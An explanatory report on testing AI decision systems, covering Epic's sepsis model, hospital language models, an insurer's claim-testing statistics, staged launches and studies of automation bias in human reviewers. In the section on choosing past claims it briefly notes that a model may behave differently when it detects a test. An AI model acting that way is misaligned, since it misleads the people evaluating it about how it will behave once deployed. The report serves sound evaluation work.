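In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that can damage organs. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

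Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help the doctors. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded any alert that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh,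 one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. Michigan's figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants early warnings.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of several hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It beat the first version at all four, but the results varied a lot.

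| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The row of cut-offs matters most to a deployer. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's results. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients, which may explain part of the difference between them. The last row is easy to miss. The model can't produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so it gave no useful score for up to 30% of sepsis cases, and the AUC leaves those cases out.

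Replacing the old version has been slow. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Local tests of language models

Lausanne University Hospital wanted language models small enough to run on its own computers, so that patient records would never leave the building. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tried six of them on the hospital's French records. In the easiest task, they hid two invented sentences about a purple dinosaur in long discharge letters and asked what colour the dinosaur was. The best model had an F1 score of 99.8%. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds.)

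The same models did badly at tasks the hospital might actually want done. Their best F1 score for finding names, dates and other identifying details in records was 0.34, compared with 0.94 for an older type of language model trained specifically for this task. Their best score for finding side effects of cancer treatment was 0.35. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of the translations from one model, a version its makers had adapted for medicine.

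The results show that a model's performance on an easy test can reveal little about its performance on a hard test of the same documents. These models were small, and the researchers gave them no worked examples, so a leading model might perform differently.

Stronger models can fail in a similar way. Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes how the British research foundation turned its own past projects into tests for Anthropic's Claude. In one test, Claude had to combine messy spreadsheets into a single dataset, and every run succeeded. Nesta then used spreadsheets whose reporting method changed partway through the series, and told the model to deal with any such changes. Every run returned a clean dataset that was wrong. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt gave the year of the change, and all succeeded when it said exactly what had changed.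 Nesta first ran the tests on Opus 4.6 and saw no visible difference on the newer Fable 5. It doesn't say how many runs it did, but the model failed every run of a task that resembles ordinary office work, which is still worth knowing before giving it such work.

Running a model several times doesn't necessarily expose its mistakes. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 remembered a published study of 7,802 eyes, then gave it the study's data and compared its work with the published analysis. Some errors recurred identically in independent runs, so agreement between runs was poor evidence that the answer was right.

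### Choosing past claims and settling the answers

The insurer first draws the random sample of past claims that its specification calls for. Whoever owns the testing stage should draw it, not the supplier. Real claims are better than invented ones because they contain problems nobody would think to invent. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test may also be less likely to recognise real claims as one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) investigates this second advantage, using past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

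Each file should contain only what a handler would have had on the day of the decision. If it still includes a refusal letter or a note from an appeal, the system can find the answer there. Staff must also choose test claims that nobody used to build the system or adjust its instructions. Each time staff rewrite the instructions after seeing the results, they fit the system a little more closely to those claims, so they should base the launch decision on results from a fresh set.

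Next, the two senior handlers settle the right answers, as the specification requires. They do this before seeing the system's recommendations, because they might otherwise accept them in doubtful cases, and the system would then be tested against its own answers. The *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, which concerns psychiatric notes, suggests a minimum of 100 local notes, two independent clinicians and pass marks fixed in advance. It also recommends that agreement between the clinicians reach a kappa of at least 0.70.

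Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If A is the share of cases on which two people agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C). Suppose the senior handlers agree on 94% of claims. If each refuses 20% of them, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is 0.81. If each refuses only 5%, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is 0.37. In the second case, the handlers agree that most claims are valid but often disagree about which to refuse, so the insurer should clarify its rules before it tests the system against their answers.

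A minimum of 100 cases can also be too few to measure how often the model makes the errors that matter. If only ten of the 100 notes should trigger a warning and the model catches nine, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

### What 200 claims can show

Suppose the system's recommendation is wrong on 8 of 200 claims, or 4%. Another 200 claims would probably give a slightly different count, so the insurer needs a range around this figure. The usual choice is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The Wilson interval suits rare errors. With p as the observed error rate, n as the number of claims and z = 1.96, its two ends are

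(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a test finds 8 errors in 200 claims, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 8%. At 10,000 claims a month, the system could be making between 200 and 800 wrong recommendations.

The testers might also look for privacy breaches, such as one claimant's details appearing in another's summary, and find none. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of finding none in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. For 200 claims, that rate is 1.5%, so finding none in the test is still compatible with 150 breaches a month. To rule out more than ten a month (0.1%), the insurer would need to test 3,000 claims without finding a breach. Software could do much of that checking, for example by looking for names and policy numbers that don't belong to the file.

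### Comparing the system with the present process

Whether an error rate of 4% is good depends on the current error rate. Suppose the senior handlers' answers show that the original handlers got 10 of the same 200 claims wrong, or 5%, and that the system also got 4 of those 10 wrong. That leaves 4 claims that only the system got wrong and 6 that only the original handlers did. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 10 claims would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 6 would occur about three times in four. The test therefore gives almost no reason to think that the system is more accurate.

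To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one percentage point between the system and the original handlers, the insurer would need about 3,900 claims. The senior handlers need to examine only the claims on which the two disagree, which would be about 195 if they disagree on 5%. Each decision is to pay or refuse, so when the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the claim doesn't affect the difference between them. Examining only disagreements doesn't reveal errors that the system and the handlers share, so the insurer still needs the random sample of 200 to estimate the total.

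The ranking may also reverse when errors are weighted by the harm they do. Suppose the system's 8 errors are 2 wrong refusals and 6 wrong payments, while the handlers' 10 are 1 wrong refusal and 9 wrong payments. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong payment, the system scores 2 × 5 + 6 = 16 and the handlers score 1 × 5 + 9 = 14, so the system does more harm despite making fewer errors.

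Whoever judges free text should not know whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), blinded panels of doctors rated the answers that five language models and Kenyan clinicians gave to 507 locally written cases. What a test shows also depends on the standard used for judging. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's antibiotic choices with those of clinicians in 493 past hospital admissions and found that the model's choices agreed better with a set of prescribing rules. According to the paper, this isn't evidence that patients would have done better.

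### Results for separate groups

An average can hide opposite problems in different groups. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston, without local adjustment and with the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Overall, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases and falsely flagged 12% of patients without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases and almost never raised a false alarm. Among those over 69, it caught 67% but falsely flagged nearly a third of the patients without sepsis.

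Estimates from small groups are imprecise. The youngest group had 54 sepsis cases, so the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%. For the insurer, suppose 20 of the 200 claims concern water damage and the system gets 4 of them wrong. The error rate for those claims is 20%, with an interval of about 8% to 42%. The sensible response is to draw and examine another 100 water-damage claims. The insurer then has to weight each claim type by its share of normal business when calculating the overall error rate, or the extra claims will make the system look worse than it is.

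### Running the system silently

In a silent run, or shadow mode, the system processes live cases while staff make decisions as before, without seeing its output. This exposes problems that tests on past files can miss, such as documents that arrive late or a data feed that breaks. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model predicted how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay. The hospital kept the predictions hidden from clinicians for six months, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes this trial.

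*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent run of a model that predicts homelessness, in which its predictions weren't used to decide who got help. In September 2022 the researchers listed the 100 people whom the model put at greatest risk, while a public programme went on choosing whom to help with rent. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. The programme had helped only 12 of the 100, and following the model would have directed help to 17 of the 22 whom the programme missed. The run couldn't show whether rent assistance would have kept those 17 housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

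A silent run is useful only if someone establishes the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such trials and found that most reported technical measures like AUC, while far fewer checked the outputs against what was true on site. Checking was easy for Great Ormond Street, since every patient eventually goes home. The insurer has no later event to show whether a policy covered a loss, so its senior handlers have to examine the disagreements, about 500 in a month of 10,000 claims if the rate stays at 5%.

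### Testing staff and system together

Claimants receive the decision a handler makes after seeing the system's recommendation, and neither the handlers' record nor the system's predicts how good that decision will be. In the 200 claims, the system makes 8 wrong recommendations and 192 right ones. If handlers catch 4 of the wrong ones but mistakenly overrule 6 of the right ones, 10 final decisions are wrong (the 4 they missed and the 6 they overruled), which is 5% and no better than before. If they catch 6 and mistakenly overrule 2, the same system leads to only 4 wrong decisions, or 2%.

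The insurer can measure this by giving handlers claims whose correct answers are already known and deciding at random which ones come with a recommendation. The handlers need their normal workload and screen, because people who have an hour for each file will catch errors they would miss at their usual pace. The testers should also record the time per claim. A later section covers experiments on how reviewers behave.

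Test results also depend on how closely the scoring matches the way staff receive the output. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by stay, and 24 when counted by prediction. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop with their locally adjusted models, but they calculated it differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

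Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think that early false alarms triggered the mute, which then blocked alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that added the mute after testing the model would have been using an untested system.

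### Launching in stages

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed in advance. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* adds that the organisation should first measure its current performance, and that its criteria should include the burden of review and the costs as well as any time saved. For systems that take actions, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* calls for a pilot with limited permissions, explicit human approval and a fallback that staff have tried out.

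| Stage | What happens to the recommendations | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Testers compare them with the settled answers | No more harm than the present process, overall or for any large type of claim |
| Silent month | The insurer stores them, and handlers decide as before | Similar results on live claims, and no privacy breach in 10,000 outputs |
| One team, windscreen claims only | Handlers see them and decide | Fewer than 13 wrong final decisions among 200 examined |
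| Other teams and claim types, one at a time | Handlers see them and decide | The same rule for each |

The insurer can calculate the limit of 13 errors beforehand. Suppose it would accept 4% of final decisions being wrong but would want to stop at 8%. The chance of 13 or more errors in 200 decisions is about 6% if the true error rate is 4%, and about 82% if it is 8%. A lower limit would catch more bad systems but also interrupt more good ones. Staff can stop as soon as the thirteenth error appears, without waiting for the rest of the 200. A separate rule can require a pause after a single serious error, such as a confirmed privacy breach.

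By this stage the insurer has paid for the system and announced it, so without a fixed rule a manager looking at 14 errors will find reasons to dismiss two of them as unusual. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system that day.

The launch decision then depends on how much proof the insurer requires. If its standard was an error rate below 5%, a result of 4% appears to meet it, but the interval extends to 8%. If the insurer had required the whole interval to lie below 5%, the system could have made no more than 3 errors in 200. That stricter standard makes sense if the system will act alone. If a handler reviews every recommendation and the pilot is small, it seems reasonable to go ahead on weaker evidence and check more of the early decisions. The insurer could also launch the system for windscreen claims only and have people handle water damage claims.

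### What a test before launch cannot show

Some failures are too rare for a test to find reliably. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 happens about once a month at the insurer, and a test of 200 claims has a 2% chance of including it. For such errors, the insurer has to work out the worst case and limit the damage, for example by capping the amount the system can approve.

People's behaviour also changes after launch. Handlers may check carefully during a pilot and less carefully six months later, and claimants may learn which phrases get a claim paid. At Wong and colleagues' hospitals, the model's alerts could have led doctors to order more antibiotics and cultures. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts might have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed level, which makes a large effect less likely. The researchers would have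 preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

The system can also change. The supplier may release a new version, or the insurer may edit its instructions to the system, which the *Practical Guide* says to treat as a functional update. The insurer should therefore keep its settled claims and rerun them after each change, adding recent claims as products and policies change. It also has to monitor live decisions, as a later section describes, to catch problems that these tests miss.

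## Why people who check outputs miss errors

The insurer relies on its handlers to catch the system's wrong recommendations. Researchers studied this kind of supervision in aircraft cockpits long before anyone used AI to settle claims, and found that people miss errors in two ways. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it, as when a handler confirms a wrong refusal even though the file contains proof of cover. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a policy has lapsed and the handler doesn't check for this.

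In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Those who had it could have caught its mistakes by reading their instruments.

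Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce these errors. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unflagged problems and followed wrong directives as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. This is probably because someone who has been warned can question a recommendation she sees, but has nothing to question when the system fails to alert her.

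Researchers differ slightly in how they use the terms "complacency" and "automation bias". Complacency usually means monitoring a system less closely than it needs. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, but other researchers use "automation bias" for errors in both cases.

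### Attention, rare errors and the cost of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This makes complacency look less like laziness. A claims handler who also answers calls from claimants will naturally attend to the calls, because nobody else will answer them, while the system has already dealt with the claim, though perhaps not well.

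Checking is also harder when the system is accurate. If 20 handlers share the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, each decides 500. If the system is wrong 4% of the time, a handler sees 20 wrong recommendations a month, or about one per working day. At 0.5%, she sees two or three a month, so she gets little practice at recognising them, and nearly every check confirms that the system was right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described the result: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

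People may miss more errors when they check a language model's text, because it often shows no sign of doubt. If a predictive model scores a claim at 84%, just above a cut-off of 83%, the handler has a reason to look again. A language model can write as confidently about a borderline case as about a clear one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

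Checking also takes time. People defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Suppose reading the whole claim file takes ten minutes longer than reading the system's summary. A handler who reads every file then spends about four extra hours for each wrong recommendation she comes across if the error rate is 4%, and about 33 hours if it is 0.5%. Skipping some files isn't obviously unreasonable, and the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking less when little was at stake. But she may misjudge which claims she can safely skip.

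### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test is to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could choose to consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

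Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group's first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18 points. That group's averages include three cases in which the advice was unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gaps on the altered cases were about twice as large.

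The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better unaided. Other work suggests they might have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate when given wrong recommendations than when they worked unaided.

Experience gives people some protection against missing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

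| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. These figures come from a simulated product that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so they don't show how often radiologists follow bad advice at work. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, also found that more training strongly protected participants, but it included only about 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

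Sources that seem to support an answer can make people more likely to miss its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer to each question with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

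In 48 of these decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. The result is still worrying for the insurer, whose specification requires every recommended refusal to quote the policy clause it relies on. A genuine clause that doesn't apply to the loss could reassure a handler in the same way.

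### Checking a coding agent's work

Those studies concern advice, but an agent hands over finished work, and a reviewer has to decide what to test as well as whether to agree. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this by having 36 people who knew basic Python each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that those checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

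People readily noticed visible failures, but when a task had a hidden fault, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 usable attempts (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the fault | 5 |
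| Produced a result that exposed the fault, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Almost everyone checked the agent's work, but the most common problem was a check that could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which looked like a second opinion even though nobody had decided what might be wrong.

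Participants were also usually confident when they had missed a fault, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them their results. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because they chose more relevant checks and read the evidence better, but their confidence hardly changed. So a manager who asks handlers whether they are checking properly will probably learn little. The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though this could be partly because fixing a fault takes time.

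A run of correct outputs may weaken checking. In one study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat this result as suggestive.

More skilled programmers did better (beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%), but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Detection also varied widely by fault, from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The insurer therefore cannot assume that its own handlers would match the 39% average. A third of the tasks contained a hidden fault, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a handler whose system is usually right. On the other hand, they had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more on a serious task.

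### Evidence that points the other way

Some studies find little sign that people follow wrong outputs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Those 12 are 10% of the readings in which the model was wrong, but only 0.2% of all readings, mostly because the model was usually right. The 10% rate is still much lower than the experiments with planted errors would suggest.

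*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors with help didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, since copying should have made their notes easier to pick out. It doesn't show that they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would also have written ordinary notes.

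People sometimes ignore good advice from a model. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong and the model was right. They were especially likely to do so when they thought no citation supported the model. Parasuraman and Riley described this behaviour as disuse. The same physicians also sometimes gave up correct answers too easily.

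Mosier, Skitka and Heers used simulated flights to test whether accountability makes professional pilots check automation more carefully. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never been there. If people who check AI outputs misremember in the same way, their accounts of why they confirmed a claim are weak evidence that they checked it.

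### The residual error rate

The share of final decisions that are wrong depends on three quantities: the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong (e), the share of those errors that the handler catches and corrects (c), and the share of right recommendations that she overrules (f).

Of all claims, a share e come with a wrong recommendation, and she misses 1 − c of these, which leaves e(1 − c). The other 1 − e come with a right recommendation, and she spoils a share f of them, which adds (1 − e)f. The residual error rate is therefore

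e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the handler catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct recommendations. The table shows what happens to 10,000 claims when she checks the recommendations of an ordinary system and of a very accurate one.

| | System wrong on 4% | System wrong on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without review | 400 | 50 |
| Errors the handler misses | 200 | 25 |
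| Right recommendations she overrules | 96 | about 100 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 296 | about 125 |
| Residual error rate | 2.96% | about 1.2% |

With the first system, review prevents about a quarter of the wrong decisions. With the second, review by the same handler more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, because there are few errors to catch and nearly 10,000 right recommendations that she could wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if ec > (1 − e)f, or equivalently e > f/(c + f). For this handler, the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.51, or just under 2%.

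Reviewing an accurate system can still reduce errors. The calculation holds c and f fixed, but both probably change with the system. A handler who rarely sees an error may catch a smaller share of them but also overrule fewer recommendations. If she caught only 30% of the 0.5% system's errors and wrongly overruled only 0.1% of its right recommendations, about 45 decisions in 10,000 would be wrong, compared with 50 without review. Whether review helps depends mostly on f, which organisations seldom measure.

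The comparison can also reverse if a wrong refusal counts five times as much as a wrong payment. In an extreme case, all 50 of the accurate system's errors are wrong refusals, and all 100 or so of the handler's mistaken overrules turn a correct refusal into a payment. Without review, the harm is 50 × 5 = 250. With review, 25 wrong refusals remain and the harm is about 25 × 5 + 100 = 225, which is slightly lower even though there are more errors. If her mistakes instead turned correct payments into refusals, the harm would be about 625.

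Review may also be worth keeping only for some types of claim. If the system is wrong on 20% of water-damage claims, the same handler reduces the error rate to 10.8%.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The break-even condition helps to explain this result. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of gains. Combinations also tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

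That last pattern makes sense because improving on a system that is usually right requires knowing which of its outputs are wrong, and someone who is worse at the task will often lack that knowledge. Chanda and colleagues' study is an example, although they emphasise the gain over unaided physicians. Their counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it. The model's error rate (e) was therefore 12.5%, and the residual error rate was 17.4%. The physicians reached the right answer in 34% of the cases where the model was wrong (c), and ended up with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it was right (f). These were exam-style questions, and physicians who had already committed to an answer may be slower to change it than a handler who sees the recommendation first.

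*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' performance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

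*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later research. In a trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither trial showed that doctors using AI were reliably better than the AI alone. A review by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them on several diagnostic measures, but it also found substantial risks of bias in the studies and in which results get published.

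The evidence that AI can help people is fairly good, but the evidence that people can improve on a strong AI system is much weaker. To decide whether to introduce the system, the insurer should compare handlers using it with handlers working as they do now. That comparison won't show whether review catches errors, because handlers could easily do better with the system than without it and still do no better than the system alone. To test review, the insurer should compare handlers using the system with the system alone.

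Failing the second test wouldn't settle whether to remove the handlers, because most of these experiments score answers to prepared questions. They leave out much of what a handler does, such as asking for a missing document or noticing that a flood has produced a kind of claim the system has never processed. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that adding a person must make the decisions safer.

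### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Laws and policies often assume that people who check outputs will catch errors. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that such policies can fail to help and can also do harm.

His argument starts from evidence that people can't reliably oversee algorithms in the way the policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and they often overrule it in the wrong cases. A policy that allows a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it therefore relies on a safeguard that may not work. The safeguard still makes the algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a system that it could not have justified otherwise. When the system makes a mistake, the blame tends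 to fall on the official who approved its output rather than on the managers who chose the system and the company that built it.

The experiment with the coding agent lends some support to this last step. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user isn't enough to establish meaningful responsibility, because people may approve work without understanding it well enough to judge it. At the insurer, the head of claims might give a handler three minutes to confirm a refusal from the system's own summary, and the decision would still carry the handler's name.

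One reply to Green is that unreliable review can still be worth having. In the table above, a handler who misses half of the errors saves 104 claimants a month from a wrong decision. Another reply is that people want more from oversight than accuracy. A claimant may reasonably want someone who can listen to an explanation and make an exception, and neither e nor c measures that. Finally, handlers with enough time and better information might catch far more errors than the participants in these experiments did.

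These replies are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't fully answer the charge about legitimacy, which depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak reviewer may help, provided that she doesn't overrule too many correct outputs. But if the algorithm was approved because of the promised review, the alternative was not to use it at all, and catching half of its errors may not be enough to justify using it. Experiments on reviewers can't show which of these cases is more common.

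Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants agencies to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review of both before adoption. An institution's review can become a formality just as a handler's can, but an agency can at least be asked for its figures.

The insurer can apply the same standard to itself, using the estimates of c and f from its pre-launch trial of handlers on claims with known answers. If those estimates show that handlers don't reduce the harm, the insurer shouldn't count their review as a safeguard. It should either redesign the review or hold the system to the stricter standard that applies without human review.

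## Designing human review that catches errors

An organisation can choose when its reviewers see the system's answer, what they see beside it, how many cases they handle and which cases reach them. For the insurer, a good change to any of these raises the share of errors that handlers catch (c) without making them overrule many more correct recommendations (f). The insurer must also be able to pay for the handlers' time that nearly all of these changes take up.

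### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a case before they accept an answer. In one common version, the handler records her own decision before seeing the software's recommendation. If the two differ, she has a specific reason to look at the case again.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants, cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

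Forcing interventions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones who most need help.

The larger drawback is that a handler who decides first has to assess the whole file herself, which removes most of the time saving the system was meant to provide. She may also defend her first answer when it is wrong, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians often did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried a design that might reduce this tendency, in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. But doctors in that trial did better with AI whichever opinion came first, so it gives little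 reason to insist that the handler decide first. The insurer could require this only when the system recommends refusing a claim of a type it handles worst.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Asking the system to explain itself often doesn't help reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

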